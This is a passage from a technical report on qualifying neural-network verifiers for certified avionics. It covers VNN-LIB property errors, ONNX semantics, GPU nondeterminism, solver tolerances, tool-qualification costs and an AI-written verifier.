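Take the network y = |x| with x between −1 and 1, and suppose that the output must stay between 0.2 and 0.8. The property is false, since y is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The file should ask for an input where

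y < 0.2 or y > 0.8

If the engineer writes "and" instead of "or", the file defines a violation as an output that is both below 0.2 and above 0.8. No network can produce such an output, so every sound verifier returns "holds". Swapping the input limits has the same effect, because no x is both at least 1 and at most −1.

The mistake can be harder to see in a robustness property. For a classifier with ten classes, a violation is an input where any one of the nine wrong classes scores higher than the right one. If the file joins these nine conditions with "and" instead of "or", the verifier searches for an input where all nine wrong classes score higher. Such an input is possible but much rarer, so the verifier may run for hours before it returns a false "holds".

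A description that is too broad does less harm than one that is too narrow. The verifier may return "violated" for a true property, but the engineer can check the counterexample against the written requirement and see that it does not violate it. A second verifier or a proof certificate would not catch a description that is too narrow.

The company can test the file itself in three inexpensive ways:

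1. Remove the output condition and run the verifier. It should find an input, which shows that the region is not empty.
2. Replace the network with one that breaks the property on purpose, and repeat this for each way the property can fail. The verifier should return "violated" every time. In the example, networks that always output 0 and 1 would both expose the misplaced "and".
3. Convert the numbers back to feet and radians, and have an engineer who did not write the file compare them with the requirement.

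Higher-level languages, such as those of CAISAR and Vehicle, let engineers state a property as something that must hold for all inputs, and can do the negation automatically. The property is also easier to review in this form, since the VNN-LIB version of a one-line robustness property can run to a couple of thousand lines. But the company would have to trust or check the program that generates the VNN-LIB file.

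### VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0

Until recently, the VNN-LIB file format added errors of its own. Version 1.0 had no precisely defined syntax and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes these variants as mutually incompatible. Version 1.0 also treated the inputs as one long list (X_0, X_1, ...) without stating the shape of the array or the number format. It could describe only one network with one input array and one output array, so engineers who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into a single ONNX file and verify that instead of the files they deployed.

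The developers announced version 2.0 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, in December 2025, after asking for comments that July. The main additions are:

- **A formal grammar.** It defines exactly which files are valid.
- **Types and shapes.** Each file declares, for example, that the input is a 1 × 5 array of 32-bit numbers. A checker rejects an index outside the array or a comparison between different number types.
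- **Several networks.** One file can refer to two networks, to the same network twice, or to values inside a hidden layer.
- **Published parsers.** The standard comes with a C++ library that parses files and checks their types, and programmers can also call it from Python and Julia.
- **A defined meaning.** Roy and colleagues wrote the standard in Agda, a language in which a computer checks proofs, to make sure its parts are consistent.

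The writer of a version 2.0 file must declare the special number type "real" to let a verifier assume exact arithmetic, and by doing so accepts that rounding may make the result unsound. An assessor can therefore see from the file whether the company's claim assumes exact arithmetic.

Type checking does not catch errors of meaning. The misplaced "and" and the swapped limits are both valid in version 2.0. So is a file that swaps the two angles in ACAS Xu, which have the same type and are adjacent in the array. Property 3 would then describe an intruder directly behind the drone and flying the same way, instead of one directly ahead and flying toward it. For networks with several input arrays, version 2.0 matches the declarations to the ONNX inputs by their order, so swapping two arrays of the same shape causes no error.

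The meaning of a VNN-LIB file depends on the ONNX version. Roy and colleagues deliberately left the operator set out of the file, so the verifier takes it from the network and must stop if two networks use different sets. They note that people sometimes fail to record the versions they used. A certification project should archive both versions.

Adoption of version 2.0 was quick but incomplete. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had files in both versions. Four of the six in the extended track, which holds benchmarks with fewer votes from participants, had files only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of the new files and fell back to version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not recognise. PyRAT's team added support for several inputs and networks, but SobolBox reads only version 1.0. Agate's own parser could not read strict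 inequalities, such as y < 0.2. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

### A precise meaning for ONNX

Even a precisely stated property is imprecise if the network it describes is not precisely defined. In 2024 the ONNX documentation described convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. For some details of other operators, it referred readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow, according to Cordeiro and colleagues.

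Valot and colleagues set out four levels at which a description can fix what a network computes:

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical formulas |
| 1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result does not fit |
| 2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and how to approximate functions such as tanh |
| 3 | The hardware instructions, registers and rounding |

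They conclude that ONNX more or less reaches level 0 but not level 1. ONNX records number formats but does not define what happens outside their range. For example, the largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, and ONNX does not define the result of 127 + 1.

SONNX (Safe ONNX), a working group formed in 2024, is trying to fix this by defining a subset of ONNX with stricter rules, called a profile, for safety-related systems. Its members include Airbus, Thales, CEA and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Jenn says in *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, that the group wants to meet industrial needs without departing from the ONNX standard.

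The profile was still unfinished in 2026, and Roy and colleagues wrote in May that the group had announced no release date. The group does have partial results. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* reports that conferences accepted two of its papers in 2026, one on individual operators and one on how a graph combines them. The code for the first, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describes each operator in words, formulas and examples, then defines it formally in Why3, a program verification platform. It also proves that a more detailed version matches the definition, and Why3 generates C code from that version. Critical Software suggests using the C code as a trusted reference for testing faster implementations, which would suit a verifier's developers as well as an avionics supplier.

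### Checking the translation

The applicant has to show that the translation is correct, either by qualifying the tools that perform it or by verifying their output. The exporter and the C code generator contribute to the software on the aircraft, so an authority would probably place them under criterion 1, which means TQL-3 at level C. Qualification at that level requires data from the tools' developers, and the tools change frequently. Verifying their output is more realistic. The verifier's parser has the same classification as the rest of the verifier.

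**Running both versions** on the same inputs and comparing their outputs is the simplest check. Valot and colleagues tested their network, which estimates aircraft loads, on 2,000 inputs. The outputs of the C code on the avionics processor differed from those of Keras by at most 0.0000007, and the allowed difference was 0.015. A version with 16-bit integers differed by up to 0.002 and also passed, while one with 14-bit integers failed.

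The allowed difference came from measures of average accuracy, so it does not show that a property holds at every input. The ACAS Xu company needs a different calculation. If each score on the aircraft is within e of the verified score, the gap between two scores can change by at most 2e. Property 3 therefore still holds on the aircraft if the verifier proved it with a margin above 2e. Sampling only estimates e, and it would miss an error in an operation that rarely affects the output, such as a limit on very large values. Valot and colleagues leave a proof of the maximum difference to future work.

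**Proving the two versions equivalent** covers every input in the region. With VNN-LIB 2.0, engineers can put both networks in one file and have a verifier search for an input where their outputs differ by more than e. This suits simplification and quantisation, where both versions are ONNX files. It does not cover the export from Keras or the generated C code, and a parser that misreads an operator may misread it in both files. Proving two C programs equivalent is much harder. Manino and colleagues cite a study in which software verifiers could not prove that different matrix multiplication algorithms agree for arrays larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

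**Using two parsers**, as the Kind 2 team did for Lustre, catches mistakes that only one developer made. The developers may still misread an ambiguous description in the same way, especially if both copied PyTorch's behaviour. Comparing a parser with the SONNX reference code would be a better check, once that code covers the operators a network uses.

**Analysing the deployed code** removes ONNX from the proof, but the compiler still needs checking, and the software verifiers that Manino and colleagues tested are not ready for whole networks. *TorchLean* uses a single definition of the network in Lean for both running and verifying it, although the fast numerical routines underneath remain unverified.

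ACAS Xu needs very little of this, because its networks use only matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU. The company can extract the weights from the verifier's memory and from the C source code, and compare both with the ONNX file bit by bit. It can then run a few thousand encounters through the whole chain on the avionics computer, starting from distances in feet so the test includes the scaling.

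## PyTorch, CUDA, commercial solvers and GPU nondeterminism

Even when a verifier has loaded the right network, it does most of its arithmetic in third-party software. Some of that software can behave differently between runs, so a problem that passes during qualification may get a different result later.

### What runs beneath α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA, which runs on PyTorch and CUDA, and it needs Gurobi for certain benchmarks, according to Ladner and colleagues. PyTorch is a Python library for calculations on large arrays of numbers. On a GPU it hands matrix multiplications and convolutions to libraries from the chip maker NVIDIA, mainly cuBLAS and cuDNN.

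| Component | Job | What an error could do to a "holds" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, splitting heuristics, tuning of α and β | Decide what to try next | Delay it or prevent it |
| List of unsettled regions | Keeps track of the cases | Make it false, by losing a region |
| auto_LiRPA | Applies the bound formulas | Make it false |
| Python and PyTorch | Carry out the array calculations | Make it false |
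| cuBLAS and cuDNN | Multiply matrices and compute convolutions | Make it false |
| Driver and GPU | Run the calculations | Make it false |
| Gurobi | Solves MILPs for some problems | Make it false on those problems |

The choices in the first row are safe because they cannot make a bound invalid. For example, the verifier tunes α and β using gradients from PyTorch. A wrong gradient leads to a poor choice of α or β, but the bound stays valid as long as the code keeps both within their allowed ranges.

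The official instructions do not fix the versions of most of these components. auto_LiRPA's *Installation* page specifies Python 3.11 or later and PyTorch 2.0 or later, so two engineers who follow it a year apart could install different versions.

On NVIDIA GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards, PyTorch can use a lower-precision format called TF32, which rounds inputs to 10 binary digits after the leading one. This rounding is about 8,000 times coarser than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a weight of 1.0004 becomes 1. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), TF32 is off by default for matrix multiplications but on for convolutions. The convolution default does not affect ACAS Xu networks, which have no convolutions, but a company that verifies an image classifier should check whether its verifier switches TF32 off.

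A shorter list of components would be easier to justify. LeCates and Wu (2026) present a C++ version of α-CROWN in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. They argue that the Python-only implementations are hard to build into long-term production systems.

### Why two runs can differ

The order of additions can change a floating-point sum, and a GPU does not always add in the same order. It runs thousands of threads in parallel, and in the fastest method each thread adds its part to a shared total when it finishes, so the order depends on timing. NVIDIA also offers a method that combines the parts in a fixed tree, which gives the same result every time on the same GPU with the same settings.

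The choice of algorithm can vary too. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a report that GPUs may alternate between four ways of computing a convolution. When an optional PyTorch feature is enabled, cuDNN times several algorithms and uses the fastest, so small variations in timing can lead to a different algorithm in the next run, even on the same machine.

PyTorch also does not guarantee that a multiplication gives the same result in a batch as it does alone. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the output of language models, explains that the batch size and the choice of GPU program can change the order of additions. In a verifier, the bound on one region could therefore depend slightly on which other regions the GPU processes with it.

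Different GPUs divide the work differently because they have different numbers of processing units and amounts of fast memory. In an example from *Hawkeye* (2026), the same computation returns 0 on an NVIDIA L40S and 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100.

A verifier's results can also vary because its attack starts from random points and its time limit allows more splits on an idle computer than on a busy one. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* page, which describes a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, lists settings that start an attack or switch to a stronger bounding method after a set time. The page gives both defaults as 108 seconds, probably a misprint for 10⁸, which would mean that neither setting ever takes effect.

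### What PyTorch promises

PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) page states, "Completely reproducible results are not guaranteed across PyTorch releases". They are also not guaranteed across platforms, and CPU and GPU results may differ even with the same random seed.

PyTorch lets users select algorithms that always give the same result for the same inputs, but only on the same platform, device and release. With this setting on, PyTorch stops with an error if an operation has no such algorithm. The *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* page lists the affected operations, including running totals of floating-point numbers on a GPU.

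PyTorch's list of nondeterministic operations may be incomplete. In a forum thread, *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user reports that a training operation missing from the list had started to vary between runs. The setting that forces repeatable algorithms apparently still fixed the variation.

### When a difference changes the verdict

Most differences between runs only change the search. A tiny change in a score can make the verifier split a different neuron first, and the two runs then resolve different lists of regions. Both lists can be valid proofs of the same property.

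A longer search can also time out, so that one run returns "holds" and the other "unknown". This difference makes the company's records look unreliable, but neither verdict is false.

Rounding is dangerous when it puts a computed bound on the wrong side of the property's limit. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1 and the true maximum is 1.0000001. One run might compute an upper bound of 1.0000002 and keep splitting, while another rounds differently, computes 0.9999999 and returns "holds". The varying order of additions has exposed an error that rounding could cause in any single run. A margin that allows for every possible order, like the one in Murray's error calculation, protects against this error in every run. That calculation assumes that each neuron adds up its products, so it does not cover convolution algorithms such as Winograd, which use a different formula.

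Repeating a run is therefore a weak test of soundness, as the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA shows. Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with five random seeds on two networks with average pooling. On one network, every verdict was the same for all five seeds, including the false "holds" verdicts. On the other, the program refuted between 55.6% and 66.7% of the false properties, depending on the seed, which fits five or six problems out of nine. They attribute this variation to the attack's random starting points.

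That experiment changed the seed on purpose. No published test appears to repeat identical verifier runs on one GPU and count how often the verdict changes. A company could do this itself by running each of its few hundred properties ten times.

Competition results give some idea of how many verdicts are close enough to the limit to be affected. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. It scores the results twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. In the main track, the tolerance changed 433 "holds" verdicts from correct to incorrect. Of these, 382 came from the sampling tool SobolBox, 19 from NNV, 18 from CORA, 12 from NeuralSAT, 2 from PyRAT and none from α,β-CROWN. These verdicts are not necessarily wrong, but they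 all concern properties with almost no margin.

Variation matters more if the network itself runs on a GPU in the vehicle. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require the property in that case to hold for every output the computer could produce, whatever the order of additions. They know of no verifier that is sound in this sense when the order varies at random. The ACAS Xu company can avoid the problem by running its small networks on one processor core, with the order fixed in the compiled program.

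### Settings that restore repeatability

In aviation, DO-178B allowed applicants to qualify only tools that gave the same output for the same input in the same environment. Making a verifier's runs repeatable, at least for the qualification tests, would be easier than arguing that its output is only the verdict and that the path to it is irrelevant.

| Setting | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN's deterministic option | Selects repeatable algorithms | Slower, and off by default |
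| PyTorch's deterministic algorithms | Replaces varying operations or stops with an error | Often slower |
| cuDNN benchmarking off | Same convolution algorithm in every run | Possibly slower convolutions |
| cuBLAS workspace setting (CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG) | Makes a handful of other GPU operations repeatable | Some speed or GPU memory |
| Fixed seed and batch size | Same attack points and same grouping of regions | Less use of a larger GPU |

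NVIDIA reports that adding up a long list of numbers so that every GPU gives the same answer takes 20% to 30% longer on an H200. The method sorts the numbers into three groups by size before adding them. It currently covers only sums and similar operations, so it would not make a whole verifier give the same answer on every GPU.

The settings in the table also do not make different GPU models produce the same results, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out. The company should therefore keep a spare of the GPU model named in its operational requirements. If its last GPU of that model fails after production ends, the company has to repeat its tests on a different model. It should also set time limits well above the normal run time, since none of these settings controls how busy the computer is.

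### Gurobi and its tolerances

MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept solutions that satisfy the constraints only approximately. By default, Gurobi lets a solution violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶ and an integer variable differ from a whole number by up to 10⁻⁵. Users can tighten both limits to 10⁻⁹ but not to zero.

These two tolerances mostly err on the safe side. In the MILP for a neuron, the constraint h ≤ u·b switches the neuron off when b is 0. If u is 1,000 and Gurobi accepts b = 0.00001 as 0, the neuron can still output 0.01. The MILP then allows some outputs that the network can't produce, so the solver may report a false counterexample, which an engineer would detect by replaying it on the network.

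A false "holds" needs an error in the other direction, where the solver wrongly concludes that no solution exists. That conclusion rests on multipliers that make the variables cancel, as in a Farkas certificate. Suppose the sum comes out as

−0.5 + 0.000001v

and the solver treats the small leftover coefficient as zero. If v can't exceed 1, the sum is still negative and the proof is good. If v can reach a million, the sum can be as high as 0.5, so there is no contradiction. Networks with very large values are therefore the most dangerous, which fits the attack by Zombori and colleagues on MIPVerify.

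A verifier can also misuse a correct answer from the solver. By default, Gurobi stops when its best solution is within 0.01% of its proved bound. For the worked network y = |x|, it could stop with a solution of 0.99995 and a proved upper bound of 1. A verifier that used the solution instead of the bound would return "holds" for the false property y ≤ 0.99997.

Closed source code makes the cause of an error hard to find, as with Marabou's false verdicts in 2023. Szász and colleagues warn more generally that advanced solvers may include heuristics that break soundness.

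The ACAS Xu company probably doesn't need Gurobi. α,β-CROWN can settle these problems by splitting input ranges, and the company can log whether the program ever calls Gurobi. If it never does, the company can switch off the MILP option.

### Exact solvers and VIPR

Some solvers avoid tolerances by calculating with fractions. The open-source academic solver SCIP has an exact mode that does this. Exact solving is slower because the fractions can grow very long, so these solvers do much of the search in floating-point arithmetic and use exact arithmetic to confirm the steps the result depends on.

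An exact solver is still a large program that can have bugs, so researchers also designed a certificate format for MILPs, called VIPR. A VIPR file contains the problem and a list of derived constraints, each with its justification. The checker accepts only a few kinds of step:

- adding up earlier constraints with multipliers;
- rounding a limit on a whole-number expression, so that b ≤ 0.7 becomes b ≤ 0;
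- assuming one side of a split, and later combining the results from both sides.

The worked network needs only a single step of the first kind. Its MILP includes the constraints

h₁ ≤ b₁, h₁ ≤ x + 1 − b₁
h₂ ≤ b₂, h₂ ≤ −x + 1 − b₂

Adding half of each gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, because x, b₁ and b₂ cancel. The certificate for y ≤ 1.5 is therefore four multipliers of ½, and a checker can confirm it using fraction arithmetic.

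VIPR could improve the certificates of Duong and colleagues, whose checker relies on Gurobi at every leaf of the proof. If an exact solver settled each leaf and wrote a VIPR file, a small program could check the whole proof. This would take longer, because each leaf had hundreds of undecided neurons, which is a lot for an exact solver. VIPR files start from the finished MILP, so the company would still have to show that the MILP describes the network.

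### Third-party components and safety certificates

PyTorch, CUDA, the driver and the GPU are part of the environment in which the company tests the verifier at TQL-5. The standard does not require the company to qualify each of them, but the company's analysis of the verifier's known problems should include known problems in the libraries.

NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* page describes 14 patch releases, each of which fixes at least one error that could produce wrong results. One error affected a type of matrix multiplication on Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, but only when the GPU was running other work at the same time. Another, present since CUDA 12.6, affected matrices large enough to overflow a 32-bit counter.

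Qualification tests may miss errors that appear only on a busy GPU, because engineers may run the tests on an idle one. The operational requirements should allow only one job at a time on the GPU. For ACAS Xu, the analysis would probably find little cause for concern. In NVIDIA's tests, the Blackwell and Rubin error appeared only with a 4-bit number format, and a similar error on the Hopper generation involved formats that a verifier using full 32-bit matrix multiplication does not need. The ACAS Xu matrices are also very small.

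The developer documents needed at TQL-4 are also a problem, because a university can list PyTorch and cuBLAS as external components but cannot write their requirements. Under ISO 26262, validation tests the installed tool together with everything it depends on.

Some GPU software is safety-certified, mostly software that runs in the vehicle or aircraft. Suppliers sell graphics drivers with DO-178C evidence for cockpit displays, and the industry group Khronos publishes Vulkan SC, a version of its GPU programming interface designed for safety-critical systems. Such evidence covers a specific driver on a specific chip. It doesn't cover PyTorch and the CUDA libraries on an engineer's workstation, so a company that buys a certified driver still has to test the verifier's arithmetic.

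NVIDIA's patch notes also include a legal notice that its products are not designed, authorized or warranted for use in aircraft. A verifier runs on the ground, so the notice does not forbid this use, but it does mean that the company using the verifier cannot pass responsibility for a wrong bound to NVIDIA.

### Replaying a certificate on a CPU

A proof checker that uses exact arithmetic on a CPU does not depend on PyTorch, CUDA, the GPU or Gurobi, so a wrong number from a GPU library can at worst make the checker reject the certificate. The verifier's runs also don't have to be repeatable. Two runs may produce different certificates, but the company only has to archive one that passes, so it can leave the slower deterministic settings off.

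Moving to a CPU does not guarantee reproducible results if the checker uses ordinary floating-point libraries. Intel's matrix library can also give slightly different results from run to run unless the user selects a special mode, according to the company's *Numerical Reproducibility* page.

A company that checks certificates still has to trust the checker, its compiler, the processor, and the code that reads the network and property files. The certificate may also cover only part of the proof. LeanDojo's *TorchLean API* describes a Lean checker for β-CROWN certificates that record the state of each ReLU as −1, 0 or 1. The checker confirms that these states agree with interval bounds, but it does not check the search that produced them. A company relying on it would need other evidence that the cases together cover the whole region.

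A simple way for the company to get that evidence for ACAS Xu is to modify α,β-CROWN to save every input box it verifies, with the α values it used. A small CPU program would then recompute the linear bounds for each box, rounding outwards, and check that the boxes cover the region without gaps. Each box takes about three million multiplications on a network of this size, so a processor core doing a billion a second could recheck a million boxes in under an hour. If a box passed on the GPU only because of rounding error, the CPU program would reject it, and the company could split it and try again.

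## Version changes, qualification kits and the market

The ACAS Xu company qualifies only the combination of verifier, libraries and GPU that it tests. If any of these is later updated, the test results may no longer apply.

### Why qualification covers one version

A program can get worse between releases. The number of wrong verdicts from the software verifier ESBMC has varied widely from one version to another, so a version that passed its tests would have been poor evidence that the next was reliable.

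The configuration and the environment matter as much as the version. The same release of PyRAT protects its bounds against rounding on a CPU but not on a GPU. Changes around alabsystems' *ny*, an open-source verifier still under development, are easier to overlook. An optional step passes hard problems to a separate solver program, which ny can find through the computer's search path each time it runs. If engineers build ny with its optional CUDA support, it also loads the CUDA libraries while it runs. If an engineer installs another copy of the solver or the libraries, ny may use different software on the next run, even if ny itself has not changed.

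Under DO-330, a company may reuse an earlier qualification if the tool, its operational requirements and its environment are all unchanged. If any of them has changed, the company has to analyze the effect and repeat the affected qualification work. ISO 26262 similarly requires the company to record the tool's version, configuration and environment, and to use the tool under the conditions assumed in its qualification. An argument from past use counts only for the version that people used.

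For the ACAS Xu company at TQL-5, the work would look roughly like this:

| Change | What the company does |
|---|---|
| New release of the verifier | Reads the list of changes, updates the operational requirements, repeats the analysis of known problems and reruns all the tests |
| New version of PyTorch, CUDA or the driver | Checks the known problems of the new version and reruns all the tests |
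| New GPU model | Names it in the operational requirements and reruns all the tests |
| Different verifier setting | Checks that the soundness argument still covers it and reruns all the tests |
| Retrained network of the same shape | Runs the verifier on the new network, with no new qualification work |
| Network with a new kind of layer | Extends the operational requirements and the tests first |

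Rerunning three hundred test problems with a limit of 116 seconds each takes less than ten hours on one GPU. Reading the changes takes longer, because research teams often describe them briefly or not at all. At TQL-4, the developer's documents must also match the new release, including the requirements for functions the company never uses.

### Aircraft outlast research tools

The ATR 42 entered service in 1985, and the CompCert compiler was qualified for a new computer on the ATR 42 and 72 four decades later. A verifier qualified today could go similarly long before its next use.

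The company does not need to keep the verifier running throughout that time, because a "holds" verdict remains valid as long as the network, the property and the aircraft's computer stay the same. If the company retrains the network after an incident, for example, or changes a requirement, it has to restore the old tool or qualify a new one.

Research tools change much faster than aircraft. Reluplex appeared in 2017, and by 2019 its developers had published a successor, Marabou. NNV, a MATLAB tool, reached its third major version in 2026, and in the same year its developers entered n2v, a Python successor, in VNN-COMP. A company that had qualified NNV would have to guess which of the two tools will still be maintained in ten years.

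The program that earned a good competition result may not be the one the public downloads. In 2026, five of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN and CORA, came from a copy of the code named after the competition or the year. Ladner and colleagues give the exact commit, which identifies one saved state of the code, for every tool except α,β-CROWN. A commit usually doesn't specify which versions of PyTorch, CUDA and the driver the program ran on. The company would have to archive those versions along with the code, any licence files for Gurobi or MATLAB, and preferably the whole computer.

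### Freezing a version

Companies that sell verification tools deal with this by keeping two versions. They qualify a stable version, stop adding features to it, and continue development on an unqualified one. *ESBMC*, the survey of that tool's history, recommends this approach and gives as examples AbsInt's Astrée, which proves that C programs are free of run-time errors, and AdaCore's GNAT Pro, a set of tools for the Ada language. Both began as university projects, Astrée at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and GNAT at New York University, so a neural network verifier could take the same path.

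The path needs an organisation that will look after the frozen version for decades and deal with the authorities. *ESBMC* suggests that a company such as VeriBee, a University of Manchester start-up, could do this for the ESBMC tool. One of the survey's authors co-founded VeriBee and so has an interest in the suggestion, but the survey's account of the difficulty is convincing. ESBMC has been developed for 16 years and has been part of projects with at least £9.3 million and €4.98 million of public funding, yet its developers still list qualification as their most significant open problem with certification. Research grants pay for new capabilities, so they are a poor fit for maintaining a frozen version.

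Freezing also has costs for the user.

Since β-CROWN came out in 2021, its developers have added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the bounds, and a way to split on functions other than ReLU. A copy frozen in 2021 would have neither. This would hardly matter to the ACAS Xu company, whose networks use only ReLUs, but a company that moved from ReLU networks to transformers would have to start again. File formats also change, and a verifier frozen before VNN-LIB 2.0 came out cannot read files that exist only in that version.

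A company that had frozen the version of α,β-CROWN entered in VNN-COMP 2024 would still have the average-pooling bug. The developers fixed it in the research version, but the fix would reach the frozen version only if somebody noticed it, copied it across and reran the tests. Leaving the bug in and using the operational requirements to forbid pooling layers would often take less work. Either way, someone has to read every fix to the research version and decide whether the frozen version has the same fault. DO-330 requires an analysis of known problems, and the list grows every year after the freeze.

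**Unsupported GPUs.** A new generation of GPUs generally needs a new CUDA release, which needs a new PyTorch release, which may need changes to the verifier. A frozen verifier is therefore tied to GPUs that will eventually go out of production.

Proof certificates avoid much of this, because only the checker has to be frozen. The company can freely update the verifier, its libraries and its GPU. A small program that does exact arithmetic on a CPU is far easier to keep working for 30 years than a stack of GPU libraries.

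### What a qualification kit contains

A vendor with many customers can do much of the qualification work once and sell the result as a kit. MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* is a typical one. It covers verification tools for Simulink, the company's program for designing control systems, and for Polyspace, its analyzer for C code. Each item in it has a fairly obvious equivalent for a neural network verifier:

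| Item in the kit | Equivalent for a neural network verifier |
|---|---|
| Tool operational requirements | The layers, file formats, GPU and arithmetic that the verifier supports |
| Test cases with expected results | Networks with properties known to be true, and others with hidden counterexamples |
| Automated test procedures | A script that runs the tests on the customer's own GPU and compares the verdicts |
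| References on the soundness of formal methods | Published proofs for the bound formulas and for branch and bound |
| Templates for plans | Wording for the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification that states the credit claimed |

The user of a kit still has to qualify the tool. MathWorks states that it does not "prequalify" anything, because qualification is specific to a project and an environment and is the user's responsibility. In MathWorks' short training video *Tool Qualification* (2017), the user's remaining steps are to list the tool in the certification plan, review the operational requirements, run the tests on the installed tool, archive the tool with the results, and summarise the work at the end of the project. One licence covers any number of projects and releases, but the kit's documents are written for particular versions of each tool, so after an upgrade the user has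 to switch to the matching documents and run the tests again.

No neural network verifier appears in MathWorks' published lists of the tools its qualification kit covers. The 2017 video names eight tools, of which two, Simulink Design Verifier and Polyspace Code Prover, come with evidence that their formal methods are sound. The current product page names only the Simulink and Polyspace families and refers customers to the help pages for the detailed list. MathWorks also offers a MATLAB interface to the neural network verifier α,β-CROWN, but it advertises the kit for other tools.

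The published material on PyRAT, DECOMON and Saimple does not mention a qualification kit either. A vendor may have one that it shows only to customers, but it would have good reason to advertise it.

### Who sells verifiers and who would buy a kit

Numalis sells Saimple. CEA, which the French state funds, licenses PyRAT and lets researchers use it for free. MathWorks sells the MATLAB interface. MathWorks and Safe Intelligence, a spin-out from Imperial College London, paid for the computing at VNN-COMP 2026. Public money supports much of the rest. For example, Ladner and colleagues thank the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the German Research Foundation.

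Neural network verifiers already have industrial users, but most of the known ones don't need a qualification kit, which provides the documents a company shows an authority to get certification credit. Technip Energies verified a network that monitors mooring lines, and Renault's network inspects welds in a factory. Neither network is airborne software or part of a vehicle's control system, so neither company has to satisfy DO-330 or ISO 26262 for it.

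In aviation those companies are avionics suppliers and aircraft makers such as Collins Aerospace and Airbus, both of which have studied neural network verification for years. They are still waiting for an aviation standard for machine learning. In a MathWorks blog post, *The Road to AI Certification*, García expected it in late 2024, and EUROCAE's latest target is the end of 2026. Until applicants know what evidence an authority will accept, few will submit a neural network for certification, and even fewer will claim credit for a proof about one.

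A qualification kit costs about the same to write whether two companies buy it or two hundred, so the price per buyer depends on the number of customers. If a kit cost $1 million to write, for example, 100 buyers would each pay $10,000, which is less than each would spend writing its own tests. Two buyers would have to pay $500,000 each, and both would do better to write their own. MathWorks can sell a kit for Simulink tools because engineers use them throughout the industry.

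The scope of the aviation standard further reduces demand for qualification kits. Its first issue covers nothing above level C, where a verifier needs only TQL-5, so a capable applicant can qualify the tool without the vendor's help. A kit would still save that applicant some work, but vendors have little reason yet to prepare the developer documents that TQL-4 requires.

A single large buyer can still commission a tool's qualification, as happened when Inria prepared Alt-Ergo's qualification for Airbus. *ESBMC* puts the cost of certifying a complex level A system at more than $25 million, and qualifying one verifier would be a small part of such a budget. In the car industry, one certificate from a TÜV organisation could serve many suppliers, but few safety-related networks in cars are small enough to verify. Most networks in cars process camera images, and verifiers fail to prove or disprove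 many properties of such networks.

### A verifier written in two months

The economics may change if the software and its tests become much cheaper to write, and Vibecheck is the best evidence that this has happened. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they told the AI what they wanted and left it to write the code. Vibecheck combines most of the techniques in the field. Bak described the work in *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*, published in July 2026.

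Vibecheck came second in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0 and ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. It settled 3,108 problems with no incorrect results. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, which Bak first published in 2020, settled 1,378 problems and came 11th, but it ran without a GPU.

A team without this background would probably need more than two months. Bak is an expert who helps organise the competition, and he knew which methods to ask for. The work also suited an AI coding tool unusually well because the developers could measure whether each change helped. Most of the benchmarks were public from earlier years, and the organisers' platform returned results to the teams. Soundness was harder to measure. Two of the 24 main-track benchmarks, SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, were built to test it, but on most of the others a false "holds"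 result looks like a success until another tool refutes it.

Tests and proofs are also taking less work to produce. Ny, whose repository credits a single author, has about 11,800 tests, and one of its automatic test generators checks that computed bounds contain the values the network actually produces. Ny can also write certificates in exact fractions for small fully connected ReLU networks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Those libraries are not neural network verifiers, and soundness is a different property from security. But a proof about compiled code is useful to anyone qualifying a proof checker, because it means they don't have to trust the compiler.

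### Cheap code and missing records

At TQL-5 it does not matter who or what wrote the verifier, so the company could test vibecheck exactly as it would α,β-CROWN. The one extra difficulty is arguing that the method is sound, as DO-333 requires. The developers describe their branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new", so the applicant has no published proof to cite. Someone would have to read the code, write down what the solver does and prove that its cases cover the whole region.

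TQL-4 is harder because it also calls for the developer's documents. An AI model could draft the requirements and an architecture description from the finished code in a few days, and an engineer could check the drafts. But the model could not supply records of reviews that never took place or of problems that developers fixed without writing them down. Bak's blog post is useful to other researchers, but an assessor would not accept it as a development record. Ny's public repository contains a single commit, so an outsider cannot see when any fault appeared or how the developer dealt with it, though the developer may have kept the full history elsewhere.

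Claude Code may also need qualification, since at TQL-4 the tools used to build a verifier may need it if nobody verifies their output. Nobody could realistically qualify a general-purpose AI model that its vendor replaces every few months. The developers would therefore have to verify the code Claude Code wrote, which for a large program takes far longer than the two months spent generating it.

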